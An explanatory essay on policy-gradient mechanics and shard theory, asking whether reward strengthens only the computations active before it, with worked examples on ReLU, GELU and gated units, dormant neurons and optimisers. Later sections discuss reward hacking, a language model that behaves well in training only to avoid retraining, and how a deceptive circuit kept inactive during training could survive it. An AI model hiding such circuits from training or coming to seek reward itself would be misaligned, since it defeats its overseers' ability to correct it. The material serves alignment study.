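# Whether gradient updates reinforce only the neural computations active at the time of reward

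## What does it mean to say that reward strengthens the computations before it?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts, a human judge or a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more common. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, chatbots this way. In nearly all current work, the program is a neural network, made of many simple numerical units joined by connections, and the algorithm adjusts it by making many small changes to the numbers on those connections.

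People often describe the effect of those changes informally by saying that reward strengthens whatever the network was computing just before the reward came. Suppose a cleaning robot gets reward while its network is identifying a piece of trash and steering an arm towards it. On the informal account, both computations get stronger. This idea is central to shard theory, a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started in 2022 to explain how trained systems, and people, come by their values. If the account is right, anyone who knows what a network was computing when the rewards came can forecast what the trained system will pursue, even in situations that training never covered. Those forecasts are unreliable if the account is wrong or right only in some weaker sense.

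### How one update works

A policy is a function that turns a situation into probabilities over actions. Here the function is a neural network, in which each connection between two units has an adjustable number called a weight. For a given input, a unit multiplies the values from earlier units by the weights on the connections, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. Activations vary with the input, while the weights stay the same until training changes them. The network outputs one score per action, called a logit, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 0 gives each action 50%, and a difference of 1 gives the action with the higher logit 73%.

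Policy-gradient methods are the family of training algorithms that make better-than-expected actions more probable. Ronald Williams published the simplest of them, REINFORCE, in 1992. The policy picks an action at random according to its probabilities, the reward arrives, and every weight then changes by this amount:

change in weight = learning rate × advantage × gradient of the log probability of the action taken

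The learning rate is a small constant that sets the step size. The advantage is how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. The gradient contains one number per weight, which is how fast the logarithm of the action's probability would rise if that weight increased slightly and nothing else changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this gradient as the direction that increases the probability of the action taken. The advantage determines whether the weights move in that direction or against it, and how far.

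The robot is in front of a paper cup and can either grab it or walk on. Its network has a single input, "trash visible", which is now 1, and one weight from that input to each action's logit. Both weights are 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The robot happens to grab the cup. It gets a reward of 1, and the training algorithm's estimate was 0.2, so the advantage is 0.8. The gradient for the chosen action's logit is one minus that action's probability, here 0.5. For the other logit, it is minus the other action's probability, here −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight towards grabbing rises by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the weight towards walking on falls by 0.2. The next time the robot sees a cup, the logit for grabbing is 0.4 higher than the logit for walking on, so grabbing has a probability of about 60%. If the reward had been 0, the advantage would have been −0.2. The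 gradient would have been the same, but the weights would have moved 0.05 in the opposite direction, and the probability of grabbing would have dropped to about 47.5%.

Subtracting the expected reward from the actual reward does not change the average update. If grabbing has probability p, it contributes p(1 − p) to the average gradient of the "grab" logit, and walking on contributes (1 − p)(−p). These cancel, and they still cancel when both are multiplied by the same constant, so the subtraction only reduces noise in the average. But it does mean that, strictly, only a better-than-expected outcome strengthens the computations before it. A reward of 1 makes the action *less* probable when the expected reward was 1.5.

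### One number and a great many weights

The reward holds very little information. When developers train language models, a whole answer may get one number. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard reward model as a network that outputs a single score for a complete response. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) defines the advantage as that score minus a baseline for the prompt. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that the model writes one at a time), so the same advantage multiplies every token's gradient. If a correct answer contains a pointless digression, the update makes the digression more likely too.

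The same goes for a robot's sequence of actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that after a high-reward run, REINFORCE raises the probability of all the actions taken. These include actions that did not contribute to the reward, and it takes many episodes for their effects to average out. So for plain REINFORCE, the slogan is close to literally true *of actions over time*. Lambert describes two ways to assign credit more finely. Value functions predict the remaining reward at each token, so each token can have its own advantage, and process reward models score the separate steps of a piece of reasoning.

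Within the network, backpropagation assigns credit for a single action. It starts from the log probability of the action and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule to calculate a slope for every weight. The reward plays no part in this calculation. It enters afterwards through the advantage, which multiplies all the slopes by the same number. Doubling the advantage doubles every weight change and reversing its sign reverses them all, but each weight's share of the credit for that action stays the same.

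By contrast, *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, 2020) describes networks in which every unit receives the same reward. Each unit fires at random, with its own probability, and after a good outcome it becomes more likely to repeat what it just did. A unit whose firing had no effect on the arm is therefore reinforced as much as one that steered it. Chung says these networks lack structural credit assignment, because a single signal has to evaluate the collective action of all the units.

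The broadcast rule still works on average. Chung restates Williams's theorem that the expected update to each unit follows the true gradient of the return, because undeserved reinforcement cancels out over many trials. But the updates are noisy, which Chung says limits such networks to simple tasks. Chung instead rewarded each hidden unit for growth in its outgoing weights. Networks trained this way learned much faster than with the broadcast rule and slightly slower than with backpropagation. Large systems use backpropagation, which *Learning to solve the credit assignment problem* (2019) describes as the only method known to solve reinforcement-learning problems at scale.

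"Reward strengthens whatever was active" describes a single broadcast update reasonably well, but it does not obviously describe what happens in the networks people train.

### Turner's claim

The best-known statement of the idea is Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner mainly argues against the belief that a system trained on reward will come to want reward. He calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, and argues that nothing in the mathematics makes trained systems reward optimizers by default. He compares reward to a chisel that cuts grooves into the network, so what the network comes to want need not resemble the reward that shaped it.

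He begins with a person eating pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as thinking that seeing friends would be fun and that the shop is nearby, deciding to take out a wallet, and deciding to bite a slice near the mouth. These become more likely in similar situations. Reward also strengthens a thought such as "this will be so rewarding", but only if the person was already having it.

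In the other example, a human trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Turner avoids the word "reward" here because of its pleasant associations and calls the button a "cognition-updater". While the AI is putting trash away, its network is presumably processing the trash and the can, so the update strengthens a rule along the lines of "if the trash classifier responds near the centre of the view, run the grabbing routine". If the AI later learns what the button does, it would seem to have no reason to seize it, because its past updates strengthened computations about trash and none about getting updated.

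Turner considered the objection that an early network might instead have run "if putting trash away will lead to reward, grab it", in which case the update would have strengthened that computation. He replied that if the room were blue, the network could equally have run "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, grab it", yet nobody worries that the robot will come to value blue walls. He saw no reason to single out either thought in advance.

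Pope and Turner extended the idea to people in an essay later in 2022. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's short summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, gives an example. A friend's smile triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet up or telling a joke. This creates a "friendship-shard" that pushes the person towards the friend's company whenever the friend is near. A shard is a computation, built by past reinforcement, that influences decisions in the contexts that activate it. The theory holds that human values are made of shards.

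### What Turner took back

On 15 November 2022, Turner added a note to the essay explaining that the original had described reward as reinforcing the computations that preceded it in policy-gradient methods. He wrote, "This is not true in general." The new text describes reward as upweighting certain kinds of actions in certain kinds of situations.

This revision weakens the claim more than it may seem to. The old wording requires that the network already contain something for reward to reinforce. The new wording describes what the policy does and leaves open how the weights bring that about. Changes to the weights might strengthen an existing circuit (a set of connected units and weights that carry out an identifiable computation), weaken a competing one, or create a new one. The current text even calls reward "the creator of new lines of cognition entirely". But further down, Turner still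 says that reward reinforces the computations that lead to it, so a reader could find support for either version on the same page. Another note, from 18 September 2023, narrows the scope to model-free policy-gradient algorithms, meaning those that do not plan with a learned model of the world.

In 2022 Turner argued, roughly, that reward-seeking can become a system's main goal only if training reinforces it early on, and that early on the system knows nothing about reward, so there is no reward-seeking to reinforce. This is plausible for a robot that starts from random weights, but it fails for a language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text (a stage known as pretraining) before reinforcement learning begins. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner concedes that he had not taken this into account. Pretrained models already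 have the concept of reward, so thoughts about reward can be present when a reward arrives, and training can strengthen them. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

The old argument and the corrected one both rest on the assumption that training strengthens what is already there. They differ only in their list of what is already there, and that difference changes the forecast considerably.

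### Active, responsible, or favourable

Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "the computations before it", which can pick out different sets of things. Put the robot back in front of its paper cup, now with a richer network. Call any part of the network that raises or lowers the logits of actions a component, and suppose there are four:

- A trash detector is running and adds 2 to the lead of grabbing over walking on.
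- A battery monitor is running and subtracts 1, because the charger is down the hall.
- A wall-colour detector is running but raises both logits equally, so it adds nothing to the lead.
- A drinks-can detector is silent, since this is a cup. Had it been running, it would have added 1.

The lead is 1, grabbing has a probability of 73%, the robot grabs, and the outcome is better than expected. Which components should gain?

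| Component | Active? | Responsible? | Would more of it have favoured grabbing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trash detector | yes | yes: without it, 27% | yes |
| Battery monitor | yes | only for holding it back: without it, 88% | no |
| Wall-colour detector | yes | no: without it, still 73% | no |
| Can detector | no | no | yes: with it, 88% |

If reward strengthens whatever was *active* on the current input, the battery monitor and the wall-colour detector are strengthened along with the trash detector. This is strange for the battery monitor, which was pushing against the grab. If reward strengthens what was *responsible*, meaning what made a difference to the action, only the trash detector is strengthened. If reward strengthens what *would have favoured the action*, the trash detector is strengthened, the battery monitor is weakened, and the can detector could be strengthened even though it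 never ran.

The shard-theory literature contains all of these, sometimes within a page of one another. David Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), gives the clearest example of the "active" reading. Udell imagines a baby who gets a lollipop onto its tongue by accident. The brain's inborn reward circuitry is too crude to identify which computations helped, so Udell suggests that it could plausibly reinforce everything that was running over the last 30 seconds, minus what was running just before that. This rule would also reinforce random "jitters", movements that happened to coincide with the sugar. Udell expects most jitters to have little lasting effect, because they do not reliably lead to further rewards and will just as plausibly lead to the opposite. At most, they survive as something like tics.

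Udell offers the 30-second rule as a guess about the brain, and it is much closer to Chung's broadcast rule than to backpropagation. But he concludes from it that simple reinforcement learners in general will absorb many different proxies for whatever earns reward. This could still be true of neural networks, but it would need support other than the 30-second rule.

In the pizza story, Turner explicitly uses the "responsible" reading, describing credit assignment as identifying which thoughts were responsible. The policy-gradient formula is closest to the last reading, because a gradient measures how the action's probability would change if a weight were slightly different. It does not test whether a component caused the action. Turner's readers were already disputing in 2022 whether a thought the system never had can be strengthened this way.

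Some writers have loosened the claim to make it safer. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, a distillation of the theory, says that reinforcement events "roughly" strengthen the computations that precede them. The qualifier is there partly because a network will run the same computation in many contexts similar to the original one. It also covers training algorithms that rely on a learned estimate of how promising a state is, where an error in the estimate can strengthen an action that never helped to earn reward. These qualifications are sensible, but the distillation includes the complaint that, for pure policy-gradient training, the resulting definition of a shard is so broad that it is hard to get non-obvious, falsifiable predictions from it. The word "precede" is very loose, since it applies to all three of the components that were running in the robot before the reward.

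### A change in weights and a change in behaviour

"Strengthened" is ambiguous in a second way, independent of the first. It may mean that some weights changed, or that the policy now acts differently. The update formula directly gives the change in weights, but forecasting the policy's values requires knowing how its behavior changed in situations outside training.

Suppose the update raises the robot's lead of grabbing from 1 to 1.5, which raises the probability from 73% to 82%. The trash detector could now contribute 2.5 instead of 2, or the battery monitor could subtract 0.5 instead of 1. In front of the cup, the two robots behave identically. If the trash is removed and the battery stays as it was, the trash detector contributes nothing. The robot with the stronger trash detector then grabs at the empty floor 27% of the time, as it did before the update, while the robot with the weaker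 battery monitor does so 38% of the time.

A component can also gain strength with almost no visible effect. If the cup stands beside a hot stove and other components leave grabbing's score 6 behind, adding 0.5 to the trash detector's contribution raises the probability of grabbing from about 0.2% to 0.4%. An engineer would see a clear change in the weights but would probably notice none in the robot's behavior.

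Turner acknowledges this gap in a footnote to the 2022 essay, where he treats "reward reinforces existing thoughts" as ultimately a claim about how updates depend on the weights a network already has. The shard theorists' predictions, however, are about what a system will go on to seek, and that depends a good deal on which of the two robots training has produced. The robot whose battery monitor lost influence now does less to avoid running out of charge, but an observer could not have learned this by watching it pick up the cup.

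## Which weights does a single update change?

Both of those robots now grab the cup 82% of the time, and they differ only in their weights. A short rule determines how much each weight changes in an update. For one common type of unit, the rule makes the slogan literally true, because a unit that is off when the reward arrives keeps all its weights unchanged. With other types of unit, and with the optimisers that engineers use, the slogan is only roughly true, and sometimes false.

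### The rule for one weight

A unit's pre-activation is the weighted sum of its incoming activations, before the unit applies its own function. If a sending unit's activation is 3 and the weight on its connection rises by 0.01, the receiving unit's pre-activation rises by 0.03. If the sending unit's activation is 0, changing that weight has no effect on the pre-activation.

The other thing that matters is how much the receiving unit affects the action. Its error signal is how fast the log probability of the action taken would rise if its pre-activation rose slightly. The chain rule multiplies the two effects together, so in plain REINFORCE:

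change in weight = learning rate × advantage × activation of the sending unit × error signal at the receiving unit

As in the paper-cup example, the error signal at the logits is one minus the probability for the action taken, and minus the probability for every other action. Inside the network, backpropagation calculates it from the units further on:

error signal = slope of the unit's own function × sum of (outgoing weight × error signal at the unit it leads to)

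The slope is the rate at which the unit's activation changes with its pre-activation. A weight does not change if its sending unit's activation or its receiving unit's error signal is zero.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, derived a version of this rule for units that fire at random, like those in Chung's networks. The error signal there is 1 if the unit fired or 0 if it didn't, minus its probability of firing, so a silent unit also learns. If a unit with a 30% chance of firing stays silent, its error signal is −0.3. If a good outcome follows, its weights from active inputs fall, and it becomes more likely to stay silent next time. This doesn't fit the slogan easily, because the update reinforced a failure to fire. Williams also showed that a network can keep the randomness in its output units and use backpropagation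 for the units inside, as the policies discussed here do.

### Three units, one reward

The simplest common function for a unit inside a network is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs the pre-activation if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off.

A small example policy has two inputs, three ReLU units and two actions, L and R. The input is (1, 0), so each unit's pre-activation equals its weight from the first input. These weights are 1, 0.5 and −1, which give activations of 1, 0.5 and 0. The outgoing weights to (L, R) are (1, 0) for unit 1, (0, 1) for unit 2 and (2, 0) for unit 3. The logits are therefore 1 for L and 0.5 for R, which gives L a probability of 0.622.

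The policy picks L and the outcome is better than expected. To keep the numbers simple, let the learning rate times the advantage be 1. The error signal is 1 − 0.622 = 0.378 at L's logit and −0.378 at R's.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation before the update | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight to L | 1 → 1.378 | 0 → 0.189 | 2 → 2 |
| Weight to R | 0 → −0.378 | 1 → 0.811 | 0 → 0 |
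| Weight from the first input | 1 → 1.378 | 0.5 → 0.122 | −1 → −1 |
| Contribution to L's lead over R | 1 → 2.42 | −0.5 → −0.08 | 0 → 0 |

Unit 1's outgoing weights change by 0.378 in each direction, and unit 2's change by half as much because its activation is half as large. Unit 3's do not change, even though it has the largest weight to L. After the update, L has a probability of about 91% on the same input.

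Unit 3's incoming weights receive no gradient. Its weight of 2 to L sends back a signal of 2 × 0.378 = 0.756, twice what unit 1 receives, but unit 3's slope of zero cancels it. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, and moving unit 3's pre-activation from −1 to −0.99 would leave its output at zero. A rise of more than 1 would have raised L a good deal, but the gradient contains no information about that.

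So for ReLU units, the slogan is right that an update doesn't change the weights of inactive units. If the input (0, 1) turns on only unit 3, with an activation of 1, the policy picks L with a probability of 88% both before and after the update. If the action had been punished, with a negative advantage, every change in the table would have had the opposite sign, and unit 3's weights would still have stayed the same.

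The slogan is less accurate about what happens to the active units. Unit 2 was on, and the update nearly eliminated its influence because it had been supporting R. Being on only made its weights able to change, while the direction of the change came from the error signal, which depends on which action the unit was supporting.

Units in real networks usually also have a bias, a constant added to the sum. It works like a weight from a sending unit whose activation is always 1. When a ReLU unit is off, its bias doesn't change, because its error signal is zero. But a logit can also have a bias, which changes in almost every update. A single reward for L raises L's bias, which makes L slightly more probable on every input, regardless of which units are active.

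### Units that are off and still change

Many language models have used the GELU, a smoother alternative to the ReLU that Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. It multiplies the pre-activation x by Φ(x), the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below x. The result is close to x for large positive x and close to zero for large negative x. In between, the GELU differs from the ReLU. Its output is below zero for negative x, reaching a minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75 and rising back toward zero as x becomes more negative.

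*Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives GELU's slope as Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the height of the bell curve. A unit with a pre-activation of exactly zero has no output, so its outgoing weights stay the same, but the slope there is 0.5, so its incoming weights change at half strength. The slope is about −0.08 at −1, reaches its minimum of −0.13 at about −1.41, and is about −0.01 at −3.

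The sign of these small values matters. If the three-unit network uses GELUs with the same starting weights, unit 3's activation is −0.16 instead of 0. Because its weight to L is 2, this *lowers* L's logit, and the probability of L is only 54%. When the policy picks L and is rewarded, the update reduces this effect by lowering unit 3's weight to L from 2 to 1.93 and raising its weight to R from 0 to 0.07. This slightly weakens the unit that would have supported L most, so on a later input where unit 3 is fully on, it will support L over R about 7% less than before. Unit 3's outgoing weights move about a fifth as far as unit 1's, so "nearly zero" understates the effect at a pre-activation of −1, though it would be fair at −3.

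Gated units, which many recent language models use, are a stronger exception to the claim that updates reinforce only active computations. A gated unit calculates two sums from the same inputs, a gate and a content sum, passes the gate through a function such as the ReLU, and multiplies the results. Suppose unit 3 is gated, with a gate value of 1 and a content sum of 0. Its output is zero, so it looks inactive. But the gradient signal reaching the content sum is gate × outgoing weight × error signal, or 1 × 2 × 0.378 = 0.756. The weight from the first input to the content sum rises by 0.756, more than any other weight in the network. The next time this input appears, the unit is active and adds 1.51 to L's logit. The update has turned on a computation that was contributing nothing, because its output would have favoured the rewarded action. If the gate's pre-activation had been below zero,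 the gate would have been shut and none of the unit's weights would have changed, as with an ordinary ReLU unit.

A unit can also be strongly active while some of its weights barely change. Older networks often used the logistic function, which maps any pre-activation to a value between 0 and 1. At a pre-activation of 6, the unit is saturated, with an output of 0.998 and a slope of about 0.002. Its outgoing weights change at full strength, but its incoming weights stay almost the same, so reward can alter the unit's effects but hardly affects what activates it. Confidence similarly limits updates across the whole network. If the policy already gives L a probability of 0.999, the error signal at the logits is 0.001, and rewarding L changes very little however active the units are.

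### Units that stay off for good

If a ReLU unit is off on every input the agent meets, no reward can change the weights into or out of it. It can become active again only if the units before it change enough to push its pre-activation above zero, or if something other than the gradient changes its weights.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that such units accumulate. They mainly studied DQN, a game-playing agent that learns to estimate the value of each action. Although DQN is not a policy-gradient method, backpropagation assigns its weight changes in the same way. They divided each unit's average absolute activation by the average for its layer, and called the unit dormant if this ratio was at or below a threshold, which they set to zero in their first analyses. On two Atari games, the share of dormant units rose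 steadily during training. Units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant, and deleting them did not affect the agent's scores.

The main cause seems to be that DQN's training targets keep moving, since they depend on its own changing estimates. Sokar and colleagues tested this with an image classifier. The share of dormant units fell when they kept the labels fixed and jumped each time they shuffled the labels. Replacing ReLU with another activation function reduced the number of dormant units only mildly, so the exact zero in the ReLU's slope cannot be the whole explanation.

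It is less clear how much harm dormant units do. When Sokar and colleagues trained a DQN network with many dormant units to imitate a better agent, it got worse over time, while a freshly initialised network kept improving. Periodically resetting the dormant units also improved scores. But *Rethinking Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2026) reports cases where dormancy did not seem to matter. The study took value networks trained for 20 million steps with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, and retrained them on an unrelated regression problem. A network with many dormant units learned it about as well as one with few or a randomly initialised one. The paper's explanation is that whether a network gets stuck depends on the task. A simpler contributing reason, suggested by the single-weight rule, is that a unit that was off on every old input may well be on for some of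 the new ones.

He also found that PPO with ReLUs had more dormant units and learned faster than PPO without any activation function. This is weaker evidence, because removing the activation function makes the network linear, and that alone could explain the difference in speed.

All these studies identify dormant units by their activations. In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that activations are the wrong thing to measure in modern networks. They kept the form of the dormancy score but replaced each unit's average activation with the average size of its gradient. They compared the two measures on an agent learning to make a simulated dog walk. Resetting units by activation missed many that had stopped receiving useful gradients. It also reset many units that had weak activations but large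 gradients, and so could still learn.

Liu and colleagues trace the mismatch to three features of newer designs. Some networks add several branches together before the activation function, which hides what each branch contributed. Functions other than the ReLU let a unit learn when its pre-activation is negative, and normalisation layers rescale the activations of a whole layer, so a small value no longer means an inactive unit. Resetting units by gradient improved learning in several of these networks and did about as well as resetting by activation in traditional ones. This roughly matches the derivation, in which zero activation and zero gradient coincide for ReLUs but not for other units. The experiments were designed to keep agents able to learn, not to test shard theory, but they are the most direct evidence here that the units that are active differ in practice from the units that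 are open to change.

### From one input to a whole answer

So far each update has involved one input and one action. A language model may write 500 tokens before it gets a reward, and it runs its network once for each token. Williams also derived the rule for this case, in which a weight's total change is the learning rate times the advantage times the sum of its gradients over all the steps. A ReLU unit is therefore completely unaffected by the update only if it is off at every step.

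That condition is hard to meet. If a unit is on for 1% of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance that it stays off for 500 tokens is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The true figure for a specialised unit would be higher, because neighbouring words tend to be about the same thing, so tokens are not independent. But engineers usually pool many answers into one update, which lowers the chance again. Backpropagation also runs through a model's attention layers, where later tokens use calculations made at earlier ones, so a unit that fired only while the model was reading the prompt can still get a gradient from the answer.

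A single update changes some units more than others, rather than dividing them cleanly into those that change and those that do not. In a 500-token answer, a unit that is on for five tokens has five terms in its gradient sum, and a unit that is always on has 500. Those terms can also cancel, since a unit may help one token and hinder the next. How much a unit changes therefore depends on what else the answer contained.

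The optimiser, the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes, blurs the division further. Plain REINFORCE uses only the current gradient. Most engineers use an optimiser with momentum, which Hendrycks and Gimpel already described as standard for deep networks in 2016. It updates the weights using a running average of past gradients. Typically, each new average is 90% the old average and 10% the new gradient. If a weight gets one large gradient and then none, only a tenth of its eventual movement happens immediately. The rest happens over later updates, when its unit may be inactive and the rewards may be for something else.

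This breaks the slogan for a single update, but it would matter little over a whole training run, because the delayed movement still comes from a time when the weight had a gradient. Adam, the optimiser Hendrycks and Gimpel used in their experiments, poses a more serious problem. It has momentum, and it also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. At the first update, a weight with a gradient of 0.378 and a weight with a gradient of 0.0004 both move by one full learning rate. The faint gradients that leak through a GELU can therefore produce changes of ordinary size if the unit never gets larger ones. If the unit is often fully on, its typical gradient is large, and the leaked gradients cause only small changes. A weight whose gradient has always been exactly zero doesn't move under Adam either.

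Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update regardless of its gradient, which discourages needlessly large weights. With a shrinkage of 0.01% per update, unit 3's weight of 2 would fall to 1.81 after a thousand updates, even if the unit had been off throughout. This gives the slogan some indirect support, because reward can restore the weights of units that are in use while the weights of unused units keep shrinking.

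### Starlight's argument about active circuits

In *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (February 2026), Fiora Starlight discusses why Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus seemed unusually committed to behaving well. A technical appendix tries to get from the single-weight rule to a conclusion about motives. In it, Starlight considers how training could reinforce the motives behind an answer along with the answer itself, as the pseudonymous writer Janus claims, even when two motives would lead to exactly the same words. If this were true, it might give some protection against a model that behaves well in training for bad reasons and plans to stop later.

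Starlight begins with the sending unit, whose activation multiplies the gradients of all its outgoing weights. This makes the connections inside an active circuit more open to change. But Starlight notes that an active unit also connects to other circuits, including ones that would produce the same answer for bad reasons, and its activation makes those connections more open to change too.

If a weight feeds into a ReLU unit that is off, the unit's slope is zero, so no gradient reaches the weight or passes through the unit to earlier layers. Starlight says the same is very nearly true of GELUs. A circuit that is not running will have some units that are off, while every unit in a running circuit can be changed. Starlight concludes that if the prompt has activated well-motivated circuits, those circuits are "disproportionately prone to reinforcement".

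The step about single units is correct for ReLUs, as unit 3 showed. Extending it from inactive units to inactive circuits is a problem because circuits share parts. Suppose the robot's trash detector has an activation of 1 and feeds two ReLU units, each through a weight of 1. A tidiness unit is on whenever there is trash and has a weight of 1 to the "grab" logit. An approval unit has a weight of 2 to the same logit, but its bias of −2 keeps it off unless a supervisor is in view, which adds 2 to the unit's input. The supervisor is away, the robot grabs the trash, and a good outcome follows. As before, the error signal at the "grab" logit is 0.378, and the learning rate times the advantage is 1.

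The approval unit is off, so none of its own weights change, as Starlight says. But the trash detector is on, and it receives a gradient through the tidiness unit. Its incoming weight rises from 1 to 1.378, so it responds more strongly to the same trash. When the supervisor returns, the approval unit gets this stronger input and adds 2.76 to the "grab" logit instead of 2. The tidiness unit's contribution grows more, from 1 to 2.61, because its own weights rose as well.

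In this test, the update did reinforce the active circuit disproportionately, by about twice as much as the inactive one. But the approval circuit still grew by more than a third, even though its distinctive unit was off during the update, and it remains the stronger of the two when the supervisor is present. How much an inactive circuit gains depends on how much it shares with the active one. Two circuits that lead to the same words for different reasons probably share a lot, because both have to process the question and compute the answer.

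The sharing can also happen within a layer. Networks usually represent a feature as a pattern across many units, and one unit can belong to several patterns. Suppose politeness turns on units P and Q, while flattery turns on Q and R, all with activations of 1. The model takes an action while politeness is present and receives a good reward. With the same error signal as before, the weights from P and Q to that action each rise by 0.378. If flattery later appears alone, it gets the 0.378 increase through Q, half of what politeness gained, even though flattery was absent during the update. Applying Starlight's argument to a real model would require knowing how far the units behind two motives overlap, which the appendix does not measure.

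Even when the circuits are fully separate, an update reinforces whichever one is running. A model that behaves well only to avoid being retrained may need that reasoning to be active while it behaves well. If so, by the same argument, training will strengthen the reasoning. Starlight allows for this by concluding only that training works if the prompt has activated the good circuits, and also doubts that current models contain perfectly deceptive circuits. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that most of the reassurance comes from assumptions about which circuits are running, and the mathematics of the ReLU cannot justify those assumptions.

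If a harmful circuit stays completely off during training, the gradient will neither strengthen nor remove it. Only weight decay, or changes in parts it shares with other circuits, would weaken it. This limit on gradient updates might therefore stop a hidden deceptive circuit from growing, but it would also help to preserve it.

Starlight's follow-up from April 2026, *load bearing sincerity on the motive reinforcement thesis*, uses a different argument to defend the wider idea that reward strengthens motives, and does not return to the ReLU argument. That seems sensible, because although the appendix identifies a real asymmetry between units that are on and units that are off, the size of this asymmetry in a working language model depends on the activation function, the optimiser and the overlap between circuits, and the appendix measures none of these.

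## Must a computation have caused the action to be strengthened?

Among the units that are active when a reward arrives, some gain influence and others lose it. Under policy-gradient updates, the gains do not go only to the units that produced the action. In a small model, a component with no effect on a choice can gain exactly as much as the component that determined it. Turner's pizza story, by contrast, describes credit assignment as strengthening whatever produced the action.

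### Votes and weights

Suppose every component of the network votes on every action, and an action's logit is the weighted sum of the votes for it:

logit of action a = w₁ × v₁(a) + w₂ × v₂(a) + ...

Here v₁(a) is component 1's vote for action a on the current input, and w₁ is the weight on its votes. Training changes only the weights, not the votes. A component that isn't running votes 0 for every action.

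The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the log probability of the action taken is its own logit minus the logarithm of that total. If w₁ increases slightly, the action's logit rises at a rate of v₁(action taken). The logarithm of the total rises at a rate equal to component 1's average vote, counting each action in proportion to its current probability. The gradient is the difference between the two rates:

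gradient for w₁ = v₁(action taken) − average of v₁ under the policy

The update multiplies this by the learning rate and the advantage. The formula has no term for how much the component influenced the choice. A component's weight affects the update only through the action probabilities, which are the same for every component.

Suppose a policy has two actions, L and R, and four components. A and B each output 1 for L and 0 for R. C outputs 1 for R and 0 for L, and D isn't running. The logits are 1 for L and 0.5 for R, so L has a probability of 0.622. The policy picks L, the outcome is better than expected, and the learning rate times the advantage is 1.

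| Component | Votes for | Weight before | Probability of L without it | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | L | 1 | 0.378 | +0.378 |
| B | L | 0 | 0.622 | +0.378 |
| C | R | 0.5 | 0.731 | −0.378 |
| D | nothing | 2 | 0.622 | 0 |

A made a large difference to the choice and B made none, yet both weights increase by 1 − 0.622 = 0.378. After this update, B affects what the policy does. If L keeps earning reward, A's weight stays exactly 1 above B's, so when A's weight reaches 4, B's is 3 and B supplies 43% of the support for L.

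C was active, but its weight decreased, as unit 2's did in the earlier three-unit network. A component that supports both actions equally, like the cleaning robot's wall-colour detector, doesn't change, because its support for the chosen action equals its average support across the policy's actions. A good outcome strengthens a component only if the component is active and supports the chosen action more than it supports the policy's actions on average.

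Here too, the gains are smaller when the policy is already confident. If A's weight is 5 instead of 1, L has a probability of 0.989, and rewarding L adds only 0.011 to A's weight. If the policy picks R instead, which it does about once in 90 tries, and the reward exceeds expectation by the same amount, A's weight falls by 0.989 and C's rises by 0.989.

Over many visits to the same input, the average change in a component's weight is proportional to the covariance between its votes and the advantage. Roughly, a component gains weight if it tends to vote for actions that do better than expected. If L always earns 1 and R always earns 0, then with the original weights and a learning rate of 1, A and B both gain 0.235 per visit on average. Averaging over many visits therefore doesn't separate the cause from the bystander if they always vote the same way, and only an input on which their votes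 differ can separate them.

### What influence adds

In a real network, the votes aren't fixed, because training also changes the weights that produce them. The formula still holds for every weight if "vote" means the rate at which each logit would change as that weight increased. But influence now matters for the weights inside a component because, by the single-weight rule, the signal that reaches a unit's incoming weights is first multiplied by its outgoing weight.

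Suppose A and B are ReLU units, each with an activation of 1 from an incoming weight of 1. A's outgoing weight is 1, so its incoming weight also rises by 0.378. B's outgoing weight is 0, so its incoming weight doesn't change. The update raises B's contribution to L's logit from 0 to 0.378. It raises the contribution of A, which caused the action, by more than twice as much, from 1 to 1.378 × 1.378 = 1.90.

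So the "responsible" reading is partly right. Influence on the action speeds up a component's growth but isn't required for it. B's disadvantage shrinks from the next reward on, because its outgoing weight is no longer zero.

### The argument under Turner's essay

In the comments on Turner's 2022 essay, readers argued about whether an update could strengthen a thought that had never guided the agent. Turner had asked for a mechanistic story of how a system might come to optimise reward, and Wei Dai offered one. In Dai's story, the agent receives its reward as an input. If it is curious, it may wonder what this number is, notice that its behaviour affects the number, and eventually consider trying to increase it. It might conclude that this would be bad. But a slight change to the network that made it lean towards "good" would raise the expected reward, so Dai saw a fairly obvious gradient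 towards reward-seeking.

Quintin Pope replied that if the agent doesn't explore in the direction of answering "good", there is no gradient in that direction.

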